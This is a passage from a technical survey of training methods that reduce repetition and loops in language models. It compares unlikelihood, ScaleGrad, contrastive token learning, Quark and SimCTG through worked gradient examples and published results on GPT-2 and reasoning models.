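| Likelihood and contrastive term | +1.55 | −1.35 | −0.20 | 20.9% |

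In the likelihood row, the correct token gets 1 minus its probability, and every other token gets the negative of its probability. ScaleGrad applies the same rule to the rescaled probabilities, which are 0.059, 0.882 and 0.059. The contrastive term depends only on the ratio of the repeated token's probability to the correct token's, which is 3 here and gives 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

Unlikelihood is the odd one out because it raises the other tokens. Jiang and colleagues criticise it for this. They call a token irrelevant if it is neither correct nor a negative candidate, and they see no reason for training to promote such tokens. With unlikelihood, the push on an irrelevant token of probability $p_i$ is

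$$-p_i\Bigl(1 - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \frac{p(c)}{1 - p(c)}\Bigr)$$

With one candidate and α = 1, the push on irrelevant tokens becomes positive once the candidate's probability passes one half, as Welleck and colleagues pointed out. The contributions of several candidates add up, so two at one third each reach the same threshold. Below it, irrelevant tokens still go down, but less than under likelihood alone. If the repeated token had probability 0.4 and the target and the irrelevant tokens had 0.3 each, the push on the irrelevant tokens would be −0.10 instead of −0.30. Jiang and colleagues list irrelevant tokens as promoted unconditionally because they analyse the unlikelihood term by itself, though nobody trains with only that term at the token level.

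The last column of the table weakens the criticism further. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so lowering the logit of a token that held 60% of the probability raises the probability of other tokens, even those whose own logits did not move. Contrastive token learning with its likelihood term gives irrelevant tokens about as much probability as unlikelihood does. (In a real network all logits depend on shared parameters, so these figures are only indications.) Leaving irrelevant tokens alone is probably not why the contrastive loss works better.

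Some later researchers have sought this side effect. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied token-level unlikelihood to wrong solutions that a model had written confidently, hoping to shift the probability to correct alternatives. It made little difference. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% accuracy without the unlikelihood term and 25.6% with it. A larger model's average fell from 38.8% to 37.0%.

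Jiang and colleagues' second objection, that negative candidates interfere with one another, is stronger. Suppose one used word has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.05. Unlikelihood then pushes the second word down only half as hard as plain likelihood does, and if the first word's probability were above two thirds, unlikelihood would push the second word up.

Lin and colleagues make a different argument that seems mistaken. They note that when a negative candidate has more than half the probability, the gradient on the correct token gets larger as that token becomes more probable. They conclude that training will lower the correct token to shrink the gradient. But gradient descent follows the gradient's direction and does not minimise its size. In the example, following that direction raises the correct token by 1.10 instead of 0.80.

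### How strongly each loss discourages a repeat

The losses differ widely when the repeated token is less probable than it is in the example. Suppose the correct next word has a probability of 0.01 and a word already used has 0.05. Likelihood lowers the used word's logit by 0.05, unlikelihood by 0.10 and ScaleGrad by 0.21. The contrastive term lowers it by 0.83, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and the used word is five times as probable as the correct one. Positions like this are common, since a perplexity of 18 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of around 0.06.

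One can also ask where each loss would end up if training succeeded completely. Take a context in which human writers reuse a certain word 20% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among 1,000 new words. These are the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would give the used word:

| Loss | Probability of the used word |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.20 |
| Likelihood and unlikelihood, α = 1 | 0.11 |
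| ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood and contrastive term | 0.0003 |

Unlikelihood halves the odds of the used word, and ScaleGrad divides them by five. The contrastive loss makes the used word less probable than any new word, which comes close to forbidding it. No real model reaches these values, and real contexts contain many used words. Still, the order suggests that the contrastive loss should reduce repetition the most and do the most damage to the model's probabilities.

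### ScaleGrad on GPT-2 medium

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on WikiText-103 with each loss, three times each, and used greedy decoding with the usual prefixes and continuations. They did not report rep-4, so the table gives rep-1 and rep-3, which they counted on words:

| | Perplexity | rep-1 | rep-3 | Distinct words generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.2 | 0.661 | 0.424 | 16,800 |
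| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | 16.1 | 0.559 | 0.291 | 19,100 |
| ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 | 14.2 | 0.443 | 0.143 | 22,300 |
| Human text | – | 0.382 | 0.037 | 27,600 |

ScaleGrad removes about two thirds of the repeated three-word sequences, but the rate is still nearly four times the human rate. It also lowers next-token repetition from 62% to 52%, closer to the human figure of 48%.

Each loss has a parameter that controls its strength, and a comparison at one setting could mislead, so Lin and colleagues tried three values of each on the validation articles. Unlikelihood with α = 0.5 had a perplexity of 14.9 and a rep-3 of 0.348. Raising α to 1.5 reduced rep-3 to 0.205 but increased perplexity to 19.6. In these runs, ScaleGrad with γ = 0.2 had a perplexity of 14.4 and a rep-3 of 0.175, both lower than unlikelihood's at any α tried.

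The fine-tuned models were also tested on news text and film reviews without any further training. Their perplexity was 20% higher than the baseline's on the news text and 10% higher on the reviews, compared with 7% higher on Wikipedia. Repetition still fell on both the news text and the reviews.

Sample outputs illustrate these numbers. After an opening about the British actor Robert Boulter, the likelihood-trained model listed editions of *The X Factor* and then repeated "The X Factor New Zealand" until the end. The unlikelihood model's text had Boulter appearing in *The Last of the Mohicans* in both 2002 and 2005. The ScaleGrad model generated a plausible year-by-year career in BBC series but described *The X Factor* as a crime drama.

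Two native speakers compared continuations of 100 prefixes for each pair of models. They preferred ScaleGrad to the likelihood baseline in 84% of their judgements and to unlikelihood in 70.5%. Since the comparison included texts with loops, readers' dislike of loops may explain much of the preference for ScaleGrad over the baseline. Lin and colleagues did not ask their readers to compare ScaleGrad with human text.

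ScaleGrad helps less when text is sampled. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the baseline had a rep-3 of 0.076 and the ScaleGrad model had 0.012. Human text has 0.037, so combining ScaleGrad with sampling reduces repetition too far. With beam search, the ScaleGrad model's rep-3 was higher, reaching 0.171 with a beam of six.

ScaleGrad also helped in tasks where the input largely determines the output. For a model that writes paragraphs describing images, it raised the score for overlap with human descriptions from 10.5 to 19.4. Blocking repeated three-word sequences during decoding raised the score to 22.8 without ScaleGrad and 24.6 with it. In summarisation, the gains were well under one point.

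### Contrastive token learning on GPT-2 small

Jiang and colleagues tested their loss on GPT-2 small, with the same baseline whose decoding results appear in the previous section. Here are their figures for training objectives on the WikiText-103 test set:

| | Perplexity, 512-token texts | Perplexity, 50-token texts | rep-1, greedy | rep-4, greedy | rep-4, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
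| Likelihood | 18.0 | 26.0 | 0.710 | 0.509 | 0.617 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 18.9 | 26.6 | 0.609 | 0.339 | 0.448 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 18.9 | 27.4 | 0.520 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
| Contrastive token learning | 18.7 | 64.0 | 0.221 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| Human text | – | – | 0.299 | 0.011 | – |

Token-level unlikelihood removes a third of the repetition, much as it did in Welleck and colleagues' own experiment. Contrastive token learning removes nearly all of it, leaving slightly less than in human text. A model should match the human rate, although Jiang and colleagues describe falling below it as outperforming humans. The low rep-1 shows that this model avoids ordinary words that a writer would have used again, as expected from a loss that nearly forbids recent words.

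Jiang and colleagues also write that, despite its average score, the model still repeats itself heavily now and then, though much less often than the others. They ran the same comparison on the chatbot BlenderBot, whose replies are short and loop less often, and found the same order, with greedy rep-4 at 0.066 for the baseline, 0.054 for token-level unlikelihood and 0.0005 for the contrastive loss.

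The paper attributes the contrastive term's success to comparing the correct token directly with the negatives. As a control, it used noise-contrastive estimation, an older method that raises the correct token's logit and lowers those of the negatives without comparing them. The control's rep-4 was 0.318, hardly better than unlikelihood's. But the control averages over the negative candidates, whereas the contrastive term sums over them, so with 60 candidates each one counts for much less in the control. Some of the difference in rep-4 may therefore come from the contrastive term's stronger penalty on each negative.

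Each model's confidence in its own output was averaged over ten continuations. The likelihood-trained model's confidence rose as the text went on, which is consistent with the model falling into loops. The contrastive model's confidence kept rising and falling, as it does when a language model is given human text.

### The jump in perplexity on short texts

The contrastive loss barely changes perplexity on 512-token texts but raises it from 26 to 64 on 50-token texts. Jiang and colleagues explain that the short texts differ in length from the training texts, which makes perplexity worse for every model. They add that the contrastive model's example texts look better than the other models'.

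The difference in length can explain why the baseline goes from 18 to 26, since a model predicts less well with little context. It can't explain why the contrastive model goes to 64 on the same texts. A better explanation is that Jiang and colleagues trained on texts of 512 tokens but used the contrastive term only for the first 150 positions. A 50-token text consists entirely of such positions. In a 512-token text they make up only 29%, so they affect the average less than the remaining positions, which were trained with only the likelihood loss.

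An appendix to their paper supports this reading. When they applied the term to longer stretches, perplexity on the long texts got substantially worse too. However, the figures are not fully consistent, because an increase that large over the first 50 positions would by itself raise the long-text perplexity to about 19.7, and they report 18.7. Perhaps the later positions improved a little, or the two calculations differ in some other way.

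A prefix of 50 tokens and a continuation of 100 exactly fill the 150 positions. Jiang and colleagues chose that length because shorter and longer stretches both gave more repetition. The rep-4 of 0.008 therefore describes text from the part of the context where the penalty applied, and does not show whether the model would start to loop at token 200. The perplexity of 64 is the more relevant of the two figures for judging the generated text, because the model wrote all of it in the stretch where its predictions had got worse.

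A model with bad perplexity can still produce good text, as hyperfitting showed. Readers would have to judge whether the contrastive model's text is good.

### What readers thought of the contrastive model

Jiang and colleagues showed crowdworkers an opening and two continuations, and asked which was less repetitive, more fluent, more coherent and better overall. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The openings came from 100 random places in the test set. Before the comparison, they removed every pair in which either text had a rep-4 above 0.05, on the grounds that nobody needs a survey to prefer normal text to a loop. These are the overall results:

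| Contrastive token learning against | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling from the baseline | 58% | 36% |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 48% | 43% |
| Human text | 27% | 67% |

The first and last differences are statistically significant, and the middle one isn't. (The contrastive model also beat SimCTG, a method with a similar name that trains the network's internal representations, by 55% to 35%.)

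Unlikelihood has an average rep-4 of 0.144, so many of its texts must have exceeded the filter's limit, whereas few from the contrastive model would have. The survey therefore compared texts without loops, and readers found no clear difference between them. Unlikelihood was slightly ahead on coherence, with 45% to 39%, though this too could be chance. The contrastive loss's advantage over unlikelihood is therefore that it avoids loops more often, and there is no good evidence that it produces better text when neither model loops. The survey did not include token-level unlikelihood without the sequence-level penalty.

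Against human text, the contrastive model lost on coherence by 67% to 23% and on fluency by 57% to 27%, but was about level on repetition. In one incoherent continuation about the American lobster, the male lays eggs on the female's abdomen, and three weeks later they hatch into adult males. In another, Henry VIII grants a building permit in 758. Neither text repeats much, so counting repeated four-grams would miss these errors. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a larger model would do better, but lacked the computing power to try one. GPT-2 small would struggle with coherence under any loss, so losing to human text doesn't show that the penalty made the output worse. The contrastive model did beat top-k sampling from GPT-2 small, which suggests that the penalty at least did less harm than choosing randomly among 50 tokens.

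### Which tokens deserve a penalty

All three losses crudely treat any token already in the text as a possible wrong repeat, though most of these tokens would not be wrong at most positions. Human writers reuse words constantly, and the losses don't distinguish a useful repeat from the start of a loop.

Later critics of unlikelihood often object that its loss, $-\log(1-p)$, goes to infinity as p approaches 1. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for training models to avoid faulty reasoning, with negative tokens taken from a model instructed to reason badly. Many of those tokens are ordinary punctuation and spaces, which the trained model rightly predicts with near certainty. The paper reports that unlikelihood is catastrophic for such tokens because the unbounded loss makes training unstable. The danger is smaller with Welleck and colleagues' rule, since the correct next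 token never counts as negative. Although the loss is unbounded, the gradient on a negative candidate's logit never exceeds 2 in size with a single candidate and α = 1. But this gradient is largest when the model is most confident in the candidate, so a badly chosen negative does the most harm when the model was confident and right.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also object, in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, that lowering the probability of used tokens gives the model no guidance on what to write instead. This seems too harsh for the losses in this section, because they also raise the probability of the correct token at every position. In the worked example, each loss, combined with its likelihood part, raises it more strongly than likelihood alone. The objection is stronger where a penalty acts on generated text, which has no correct next token.

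Their own experiment is a better argument for a narrower penalty. They had a Llama model continue WikiText-103 prefixes with greedy decoding, and 26.6% of the continuations were mostly repetition. When they replaced the first two tokens of each loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let it continue from there, only 10.8% were still mostly repetition. If changing two tokens can make that much difference, a loss that penalises every used word at every position acts mostly at positions that have nothing to do with loops, and raises perplexity as a result.

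*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) still uses unlikelihood to reduce loops in reasoning models, but chooses what to penalise differently. The model first answers a set of problems, and rules identify the repeated segments in its answers. Training then penalises only those segments, each given the text before it.

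## Penalising loops in the model's own output

Token-level losses correct only the model's predictions after human text. Human text rarely loops, so these losses may have little effect once the model has begun to repeat itself.

Welleck and colleagues identify this as the limitation of their token-level loss. Their alternative, sequence-level unlikelihood, has the model generate text during training and penalises repeats in it. This also addresses exposure bias, since the model trains partly on its own output.

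### Sequence-level unlikelihood, step by step

1. The model continues a 50-token prefix from a training article for 100 tokens, using greedy decoding.
2. The program marks every token in the continuation that belongs to an n-gram already present earlier in the text.
3. At each marked position, training lowers the probability of the token that the model chose there. Unmarked positions contribute nothing.
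4. About half of all updates skip these steps and use the ordinary likelihood loss on human text.

The loss at a marked position t is

$$L_t = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $x_t$ is the generated token. Take n = 4 and the continuation "We are going to crash. We are going to crash." The first sentence stays unmarked. In the second, all six tokens (counting the full stop) belong to a repeated four-gram, so the program marks them all. A stray second "the" elsewhere would be safe, because no four-gram around it repeats. Token-level unlikelihood would have penalised it.

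The program marks tokens after the continuation is complete, so it can mark the second "We" even though nothing had repeated yet when the model generated that word. A decoding penalty such as DRY uses only the preceding tokens and starts to act a few tokens later.

The push on the marked token's logit is $-p(x_t)$, and every other token i gets a push of

$$+\,p_i\,\frac{p(x_t)}{1-p(x_t)}$$

If "We" had a probability of 0.6 and "The" had 0.1, "We" goes down by 0.60 and "The" goes up by 0.15. Generated text has no correct next token for the loss to promote, so the loss promotes the model's other candidates in proportion to their existing probabilities. That may often be good enough, since Lee and colleagues removed more than half of a model's loops by changing two tokens in each.

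The likelihood updates are there to keep the text sensible, because any change that breaks up the repeated n-grams would reduce the penalty, even if it produced gibberish.

Each such update is slow because the model generates 100 tokens one at a time. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates for their own 16-layer transformer, and 10,000 smaller ones for GPT-2 on a single GPU.

### The test on GPT-2

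These are the results for GPT-2 medium on the WikiText-103 validation articles, next to the likelihood baseline:

| | Likelihood | Sequence-level unlikelihood | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| rep-4, greedy decoding | 0.460 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Perplexity | 15.82 | 18.49 | – |
| Next tokens predicted correctly | 46.4% | 44.4% | – |
| Next-token repetition | 61.2% | 61.3% | 40.7% |
| Next-token repeats that are wrong | 30.5% | 31.7% | – |
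| Distinct tokens among top predictions | 11,800 | 11,300 | 17,700 |

Rep-4 falls by 91%, though it is still about eight times the human rate. Perplexity is 17% higher than the baseline's, but the penalty may not account for all of that increase. The likelihood updates, half of the 10,000, covered about 5 million tokens, a twentieth of the collection. If training started from the released GPT-2, as the description suggests, the penalised model may have been trained on too little Wikipedia text.

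*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) supports this reading with a replication of sequence-level unlikelihood on GPT-2 small and medium, with five runs of each. On the small model, greedy rep-4 fell from 0.550 to 0.056, and perplexity on the test articles rose from 17.9 to 18.8. On the medium model, rep-4 was 0.024, and perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.8 for likelihood alone. So the method can remove most loops without making the model worse at predicting human text.

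### What the unchanged next-token repetition suggests

The table shows that, given human text, the penalised model's top prediction is a word already used about as often as before (61.3% against 61.2%), yet its own text rarely loops. Lagutin and colleagues found the same on the small model, with next-token repetition at 50.4% before and 50.3% after. The penalty must therefore have worked mainly by changing predictions in contexts that contain generated text.

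Welleck and colleagues' results for the 16-layer transformer separate the two tendencies more clearly:

| Training | rep-4, greedy | rep-4, beam search | Next-token repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.442 | 0.523 | 62.7% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 0.336 | 57.7% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.137 | 0.019 | 60.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 55.9% | 26.7 |
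| Human text | 0.006 | – | 48.7% | – |

The sequence-level loss reduces loops more than the token-level loss does, even though the token-level loss is better at reducing the reuse of earlier words after human text. Loops therefore seem to depend mostly on what the model predicts once its own text has begun to repeat. If they were just an extreme form of the general overuse of earlier words, the two measures should fall together.

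This shows where the fault is but not how it arose. Next-token repetition counts only top-ranked tokens, so it could miss changes further down the ranking. Hyperfitting showed that training on generated text is not the only way to correct these predictions.

Sequence-level unlikelihood training reduces repetition even more under beam search than under greedy decoding, although the training continuations were all greedy. Beam search loops more than greedy decoding after likelihood training, but less after sequence-level unlikelihood training. With sampling, the penalty pushes repetition too far below the human rate. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 brought the likelihood model's rep-4 down to 0.015, and the sequence-level penalty lowered it further to 0.0003, one twentieth of the human rate.

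### Penalising tokens at random

Welleck and colleagues also ran a control in which the program marked generated tokens at random. They used the 16-layer transformer and the validation articles. Marking a random 10% of the tokens lowered greedy rep-4 from 0.429 to 0.253, while marking the actual repeats lowered it to 0.130.

They take this as evidence that sequence-level training can help without any explicit notion of repetition. But the control still penalised loops, even though it marked tokens at random. Over 40% of the four-grams in the baseline's continuations were duplicates, so many of the marks fell on loops. The downward push on a marked token also equals its probability, and language models tend to assign their highest probabilities inside a loop. A loop token with a probability of 0.95 is pushed down almost twice as hard as an ordinary one with 0.5.

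Marking 90% of the tokens for the penalty left rep-4 at 0.434 under greedy decoding and cut the number of distinct words the model generated from 10,600 to 5,300. When nearly every token is penalised, the penalty no longer favours one continuation over another. Under beam search, however, the same model's rep-4 fell from 0.495 to 0.231, and Welleck and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Small comparisons by human readers

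Readers saw a prefix and two continuations and chose the more natural one. All the texts came from the 16-layer transformer, not GPT-2, and were generated with beam search except where the table lists another method. "Combined" means token-level and sequence-level unlikelihood together. The numbers are wins and losses for the first model named.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
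| Sequence-level against likelihood | 41–17 | – |
| Combined against likelihood | 41–9 | – |
| Combined against token-level | 56–19 | – |
| Combined against sequence-level | 38–27 | – |
| Combined against likelihood with nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 47–33 | 30–6 |
| Combined against likelihood with 4-gram blocking | 50–34 | 25–9 |
| Sequence-level against human text | 30–30 | – |
| Combined against human text | 26–46 | – |

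The combined model clearly beats the likelihood model with beam search, but that model's continuations are full of loops. The comparisons with nucleus sampling and n-gram blocking are more interesting because both are easy ways to avoid loops. Crowdworkers preferred the combined model in about 60% of those comparisons, which could be chance. The researchers' preference was much stronger and statistically significant, though it was based on only 36 and 34 judgements for the two comparisons. They did not know which model had written which text, but all of them were familiar with language models and may have been quicker to spot the faults of sampled text.

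The results against human text show how noisy such samples are. The combined model had beaten the sequence-level model 38–27, but it lost to human writers 26–46, while the sequence-level model tied with them. With 60 judgements, a tie is compatible with a true preference from about 37% to 63%.

The way crowdworkers were screened probably also inflates the wins over the greedy baseline. Their answers counted only if they picked the human text over the baseline's in two check questions, and about 61% of workers failed at least one. In one of the questions, the baseline repeated "a film of the highest order" until it ran out of tokens. The workers who remained had already shown that they preferred human text to the baseline's.

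Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) ran a later test with a larger sample in *Don't Say That!*, applying the same penalty to a transformer that wrote long answers to questions. The share of duplicate n-grams within an answer fell from 0.617 to 0.055, compared with 0.010 in human answers, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. Over 150 comparisons, readers judged the penalised model's answers better by a statistically significant margin.

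The same paper also tested a penalty on n-grams copied from the conversation so far. Reducing this kind of repetition can apparently increase another. In dialogues about Wikipedia topics, the penalty halved the copying, but repetition within the replies rose from 0.014 to 0.037.

### Rewarding text that doesn't repeat

Sequence-level unlikelihood needs a rule that picks out the bad tokens. Such a rule is easy to write for repeated n-grams and hard for something like toxicity, where a classifier scores a whole text. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Lagutin and colleagues tried it on repetition, with the reward

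$$R = 1 - \text{rep-4}$$

The model writes greedy continuations of m prefixes, and the program computes the reward $R_j$ of each and their average $\bar R$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (R_j - \bar R)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p\bigl(x_t^{(j)}\bigr)$$

where each probability is conditional on the text before the token, and T is the length of the continuation. This is a policy gradient. Training makes continuations with an above-average reward more probable and those with a below-average reward less probable. Suppose six continuations have a rep-4 of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the two worst get a weight of −0.5 and the two best +0.4.

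The weight applies to every token of a continuation. If a text loops from token 50 onwards, training lowers the probability of its sensible first half along with the loop. Training also reinforces a text without repeats, even if it is nonsense. If all six continuations loop equally badly, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. Unlikelihood training penalises the repeated tokens themselves, so its feedback is much more precise.

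Lagutin and colleagues combined the two. In their main method, called implicit unlikelihood training, half the updates use likelihood, a quarter use sequence-level unlikelihood and a quarter use the policy gradient. Here are the averages for GPT-2 small over five runs, on the validation articles:

| Training | Perplexity | rep-4, greedy | rep-4, beam search | rep-4, nucleus p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
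| Likelihood | 18.6 | 0.550 | 0.67 | 0.013 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 19.4 | 0.056 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Policy gradient | 19.4 | 0.032 | – | 0.007 |
| Implicit unlikelihood training | 19.2 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

The policy gradient does about as well as unlikelihood, and combining them removes nearly all the repetition that remains with either one alone. Unlikelihood's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.033 around an average of 0.056. The combination multiplies the policy-gradient loss by a weight, which is 15 in this table. With a weight of 3, the combination's rep-4 was 0.009 and varied much less between runs. On GPT-2 medium the reduction was smaller, from 0.024 to between 0.011 and 0.013 depending on the weight. With nucleus sampling, repetition was already too low for the combination to improve on.

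Several variants were less successful. Training on sampled continuations worked less well than training on greedy ones. Rewarding each token according to whether its n-gram was new or would occur again worked less well than giving the whole text a single reward. Training with PPO, a more elaborate policy-gradient algorithm that was already standard elsewhere, made perplexity unstable.

Lagutin and colleagues did not ask readers to rate the text, and their samples suggest that text with a low rep-4 can still be poor. The prefix introduces Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer born in 1914. The likelihood model's output repeatedly says that Headlam was promoted, alternating between "the rank of CB" and "the rank of CBE", and has a rep-4 of 0.65. The unlikelihood model's output scores 0.029 but contains the phrase "related related related jargon, and related related equipment". Implicit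 unlikelihood training produced a text with a rep-4 of 0.019, but it says that Headlam served in the army's air corps from 1915, a year after his birth.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, found a way to use a reward without pushing any text down. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations, half with greedy decoding and half with nucleus sampling, so that the collection includes both loops and normal text.
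2. The program scores every text collected so far, sorts them by score, and divides them into eight equal groups. Each group has its own label, a new token $r_k$ that goes in front of the prefix.
3. The model trains on texts from all eight groups with the likelihood loss, each text behind its label.

For repetition, the score is the product of 1 − rep-2, 1 − rep-3 and 1 − rep-4. Training maximises

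$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0 \,|\, p_\theta\bigr)$$

for a prefix x and continuation y. The second term keeps the model's next-token probabilities $p_\theta$ close to those of the original model, $p_0$. Afterwards users always supply the best group's label, and so does the program when it collects new texts in step 1. The texts in the top group therefore tend to improve from round to round.

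The model still learns to write loops in this scheme, but it learns them as text that follows a bad label. Keeping the bad examples seems useful. When Lu and colleagues used the algorithm to reduce toxic language and trained only on the best group, toxicity fell further but the text became much less varied.

They tested it on the smallest GPT-2, starting from a version already fine-tuned on WikiText-103, and decoded greedily:

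| | Perplexity | Next-token repetition | rep-2 | rep-3 | MAUVE | Readers' overall rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 24.2 | 52.8% | 0.692 | 0.652 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
| Unlikelihood | 28.6 | 51.2% | 0.241 | 0.134 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 26.2 | 45.6% | 0.399 | 0.306 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 28.0 | 37.8% | 0.188 | 0.121 | 0.82 | 3.87 |
| Human text | – | – | – | – | – | 4.07 |

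Lu and colleagues don't list rep-4, but their diversity scores imply values of about 0.6 for likelihood, 0.16 for Quark, 0.07 for unlikelihood and 0.06 for Quark and unlikelihood combined. Quark alone leaves more repetition than unlikelihood. They find this unsurprising because the unlikelihood loss directly targets repeated tokens, while Quark learns only from a score for the whole text.

The combination repeats only slightly less than unlikelihood alone, yet readers rated it much higher, close to human text. This is a striking result for so small a model, but the gain may be overstated. Lu and colleagues took the likelihood and unlikelihood results from an earlier paper but trained their own models for another 60,000 steps, which took about 600 GPU-hours, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Each method had only one training run. The ratings cover 100 prefixes, mostly with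 one rater per text, and agreement was only moderate where two people rated the same text. Jiang and colleagues had readers compare texts side by side, and those readers clearly preferred human writing to the output of a GPT-2 of this size.

Quark also lowered next-token repetition on human text, whereas sequence-level unlikelihood did not change it. The label may explain this if it was also present when the predictions were measured, since it would then steer the model toward varied text in every context, including human-written ones.

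### Repeated segments in reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering can loop until they reach their length limit. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) applies sequence-level unlikelihood to this problem in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. A rule-based check finds segments that occur at least three times in an answer, and training penalises up to 256 tokens of the third occurrence. A derivation can therefore restate an earlier line once without penalty.

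Welleck and colleagues generated new continuations throughout training. Here the model writes the answers once, before training starts, and training uses the same bad segments throughout. This takes less compute, but as the model changes, the examples may no longer match the loops it would fall into.

The main training method is self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model, which can see the reference solution, predicts each token of the model's own answer, and the model learns to match those predictions. The paper adds the penalty on repeats and a second term that teaches the model to stop when the copy would stop. These are the results of the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on three mathematics competitions:

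| Training | Answers that hit the length limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 7.55% | 22.99% |
| With unlikelihood | 2.92% | 23.66% |
| With the stopping term | 6.46% | 26.34% |
| With both | 4.77% | 27.82% |

The unlikelihood term cuts the number of runaway answers by more than half. Accuracy hardly changes, perhaps because answers that end in a loop had usually gone wrong before the loop began. More answers hit the limit with both terms than with unlikelihood alone, presumably because the stopping term also trains the model to keep reasoning where it would have stopped too early.

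The choice of negative examples affected how many answers hit the limit. The rate was 3.50% instead of 4.77% when the segments came from a model that had already been through self-distillation. This fits the suspicion that examples from the untrained model are slightly out of date. The rate was 3.26% when another language model selected the segments by meaning.

### Clean examples and preference pairs

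Another approach is to train the model on good text instead of penalising bad text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *One Byte, One Token*, using a 27-billion-parameter model they had converted to read and write single bytes. After the conversion, 46% of the model's answers contained a repeated sequence of eight tokens.

On a long task in Chinese, the model repeated itself in 20% of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 long texts without repetition reduced this to zero. Preference training, which raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad answer to the same prompt, did not help. Zhang and colleagues tried it once with 169 pairs of answers and once with 218, and repetition increased with 218.

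This is weak evidence for either conclusion. They recommend at least ten attempts for this kind of measurement, and their 20% repetition rate for the original model on the same task was two out of ten. If the other figures also rest on ten attempts, a model that still repeated itself 20% of the time would show no repetition in all ten about one time in nine. In a similar experiment with 513 clean Chinese texts, repetition on English inputs fell from two in ten to one in ten, which is not evidence of an effect.

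Preference training did work on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues generated 61,600 answers and classed 11.9% as bad, meaning they repeated heavily or ran to the length limit. Training on 4,460 pairs lowered the share to 7.7%, but accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy was 92.7% when they first fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct answers and then trained it on 7,004 pairs.

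A further round reduced the bad answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers with a reasoning part, 211 had one shorter than 60 characters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to using the shortest acceptable answer as the good example in each pair, which trained the model to be brief as well as to avoid loops. They then required both answers in a pair to have a similar total length and reasoning in the same language, without too large a difference in reasoning length.

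## SimCTG and the spacing of internal representations

Unlikelihood, ScaleGrad and contrastive token learning change the probabilities of particular tokens. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) instead attribute repetition to the vectors from which GPT-2 computes those probabilities. They propose combining a training loss called SimCTG, which spreads these vectors apart, with a decoding method called contrastive search. (Despite its name, SimCTG has little in common with contrastive token learning.) The combination removes nearly all loops from GPT-2 small, but the loss alone removes almost none.

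### Vectors that point the same way

After reading each token, GPT-2's last layer produces a vector, which in the small model is a list of 768 numbers. The logit of a possible next token is the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector belonging to that token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction:

$$s(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A model is isotropic if its vectors spread evenly in all directions, and anisotropic if they crowd into a narrow cone. Su and colleagues ran a sentence through GPT-2 and found that the similarities between its tokens' vectors were above 0.95.

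They argue that this crowding naturally leads the model to produce the same tokens at different steps, but they don't derive the repetition from the crowding. The idea has some appeal because similar vectors give similar logits, but two vectors can point in almost the same direction and still give opposite predictions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the vocabulary has two tokens with the fixed vectors (0, 3) and (0, −3), the first token gets a probability of 99.8% with (10, 1) and 0.2% with (10, −1). The two vectors look alike because they share a large first component, but the prediction depends only on the second.

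Real models seem to resemble this example. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites earlier work in which subtracting the average vector from all vectors left them almost perfectly isotropic.

### The SimCTG loss

For a text of n tokens with the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, SimCTG adds this term to the likelihood loss:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \max\bigl(0,\; \rho - s(h_i, h_i) + s(h_i, h_j)\bigr)$$

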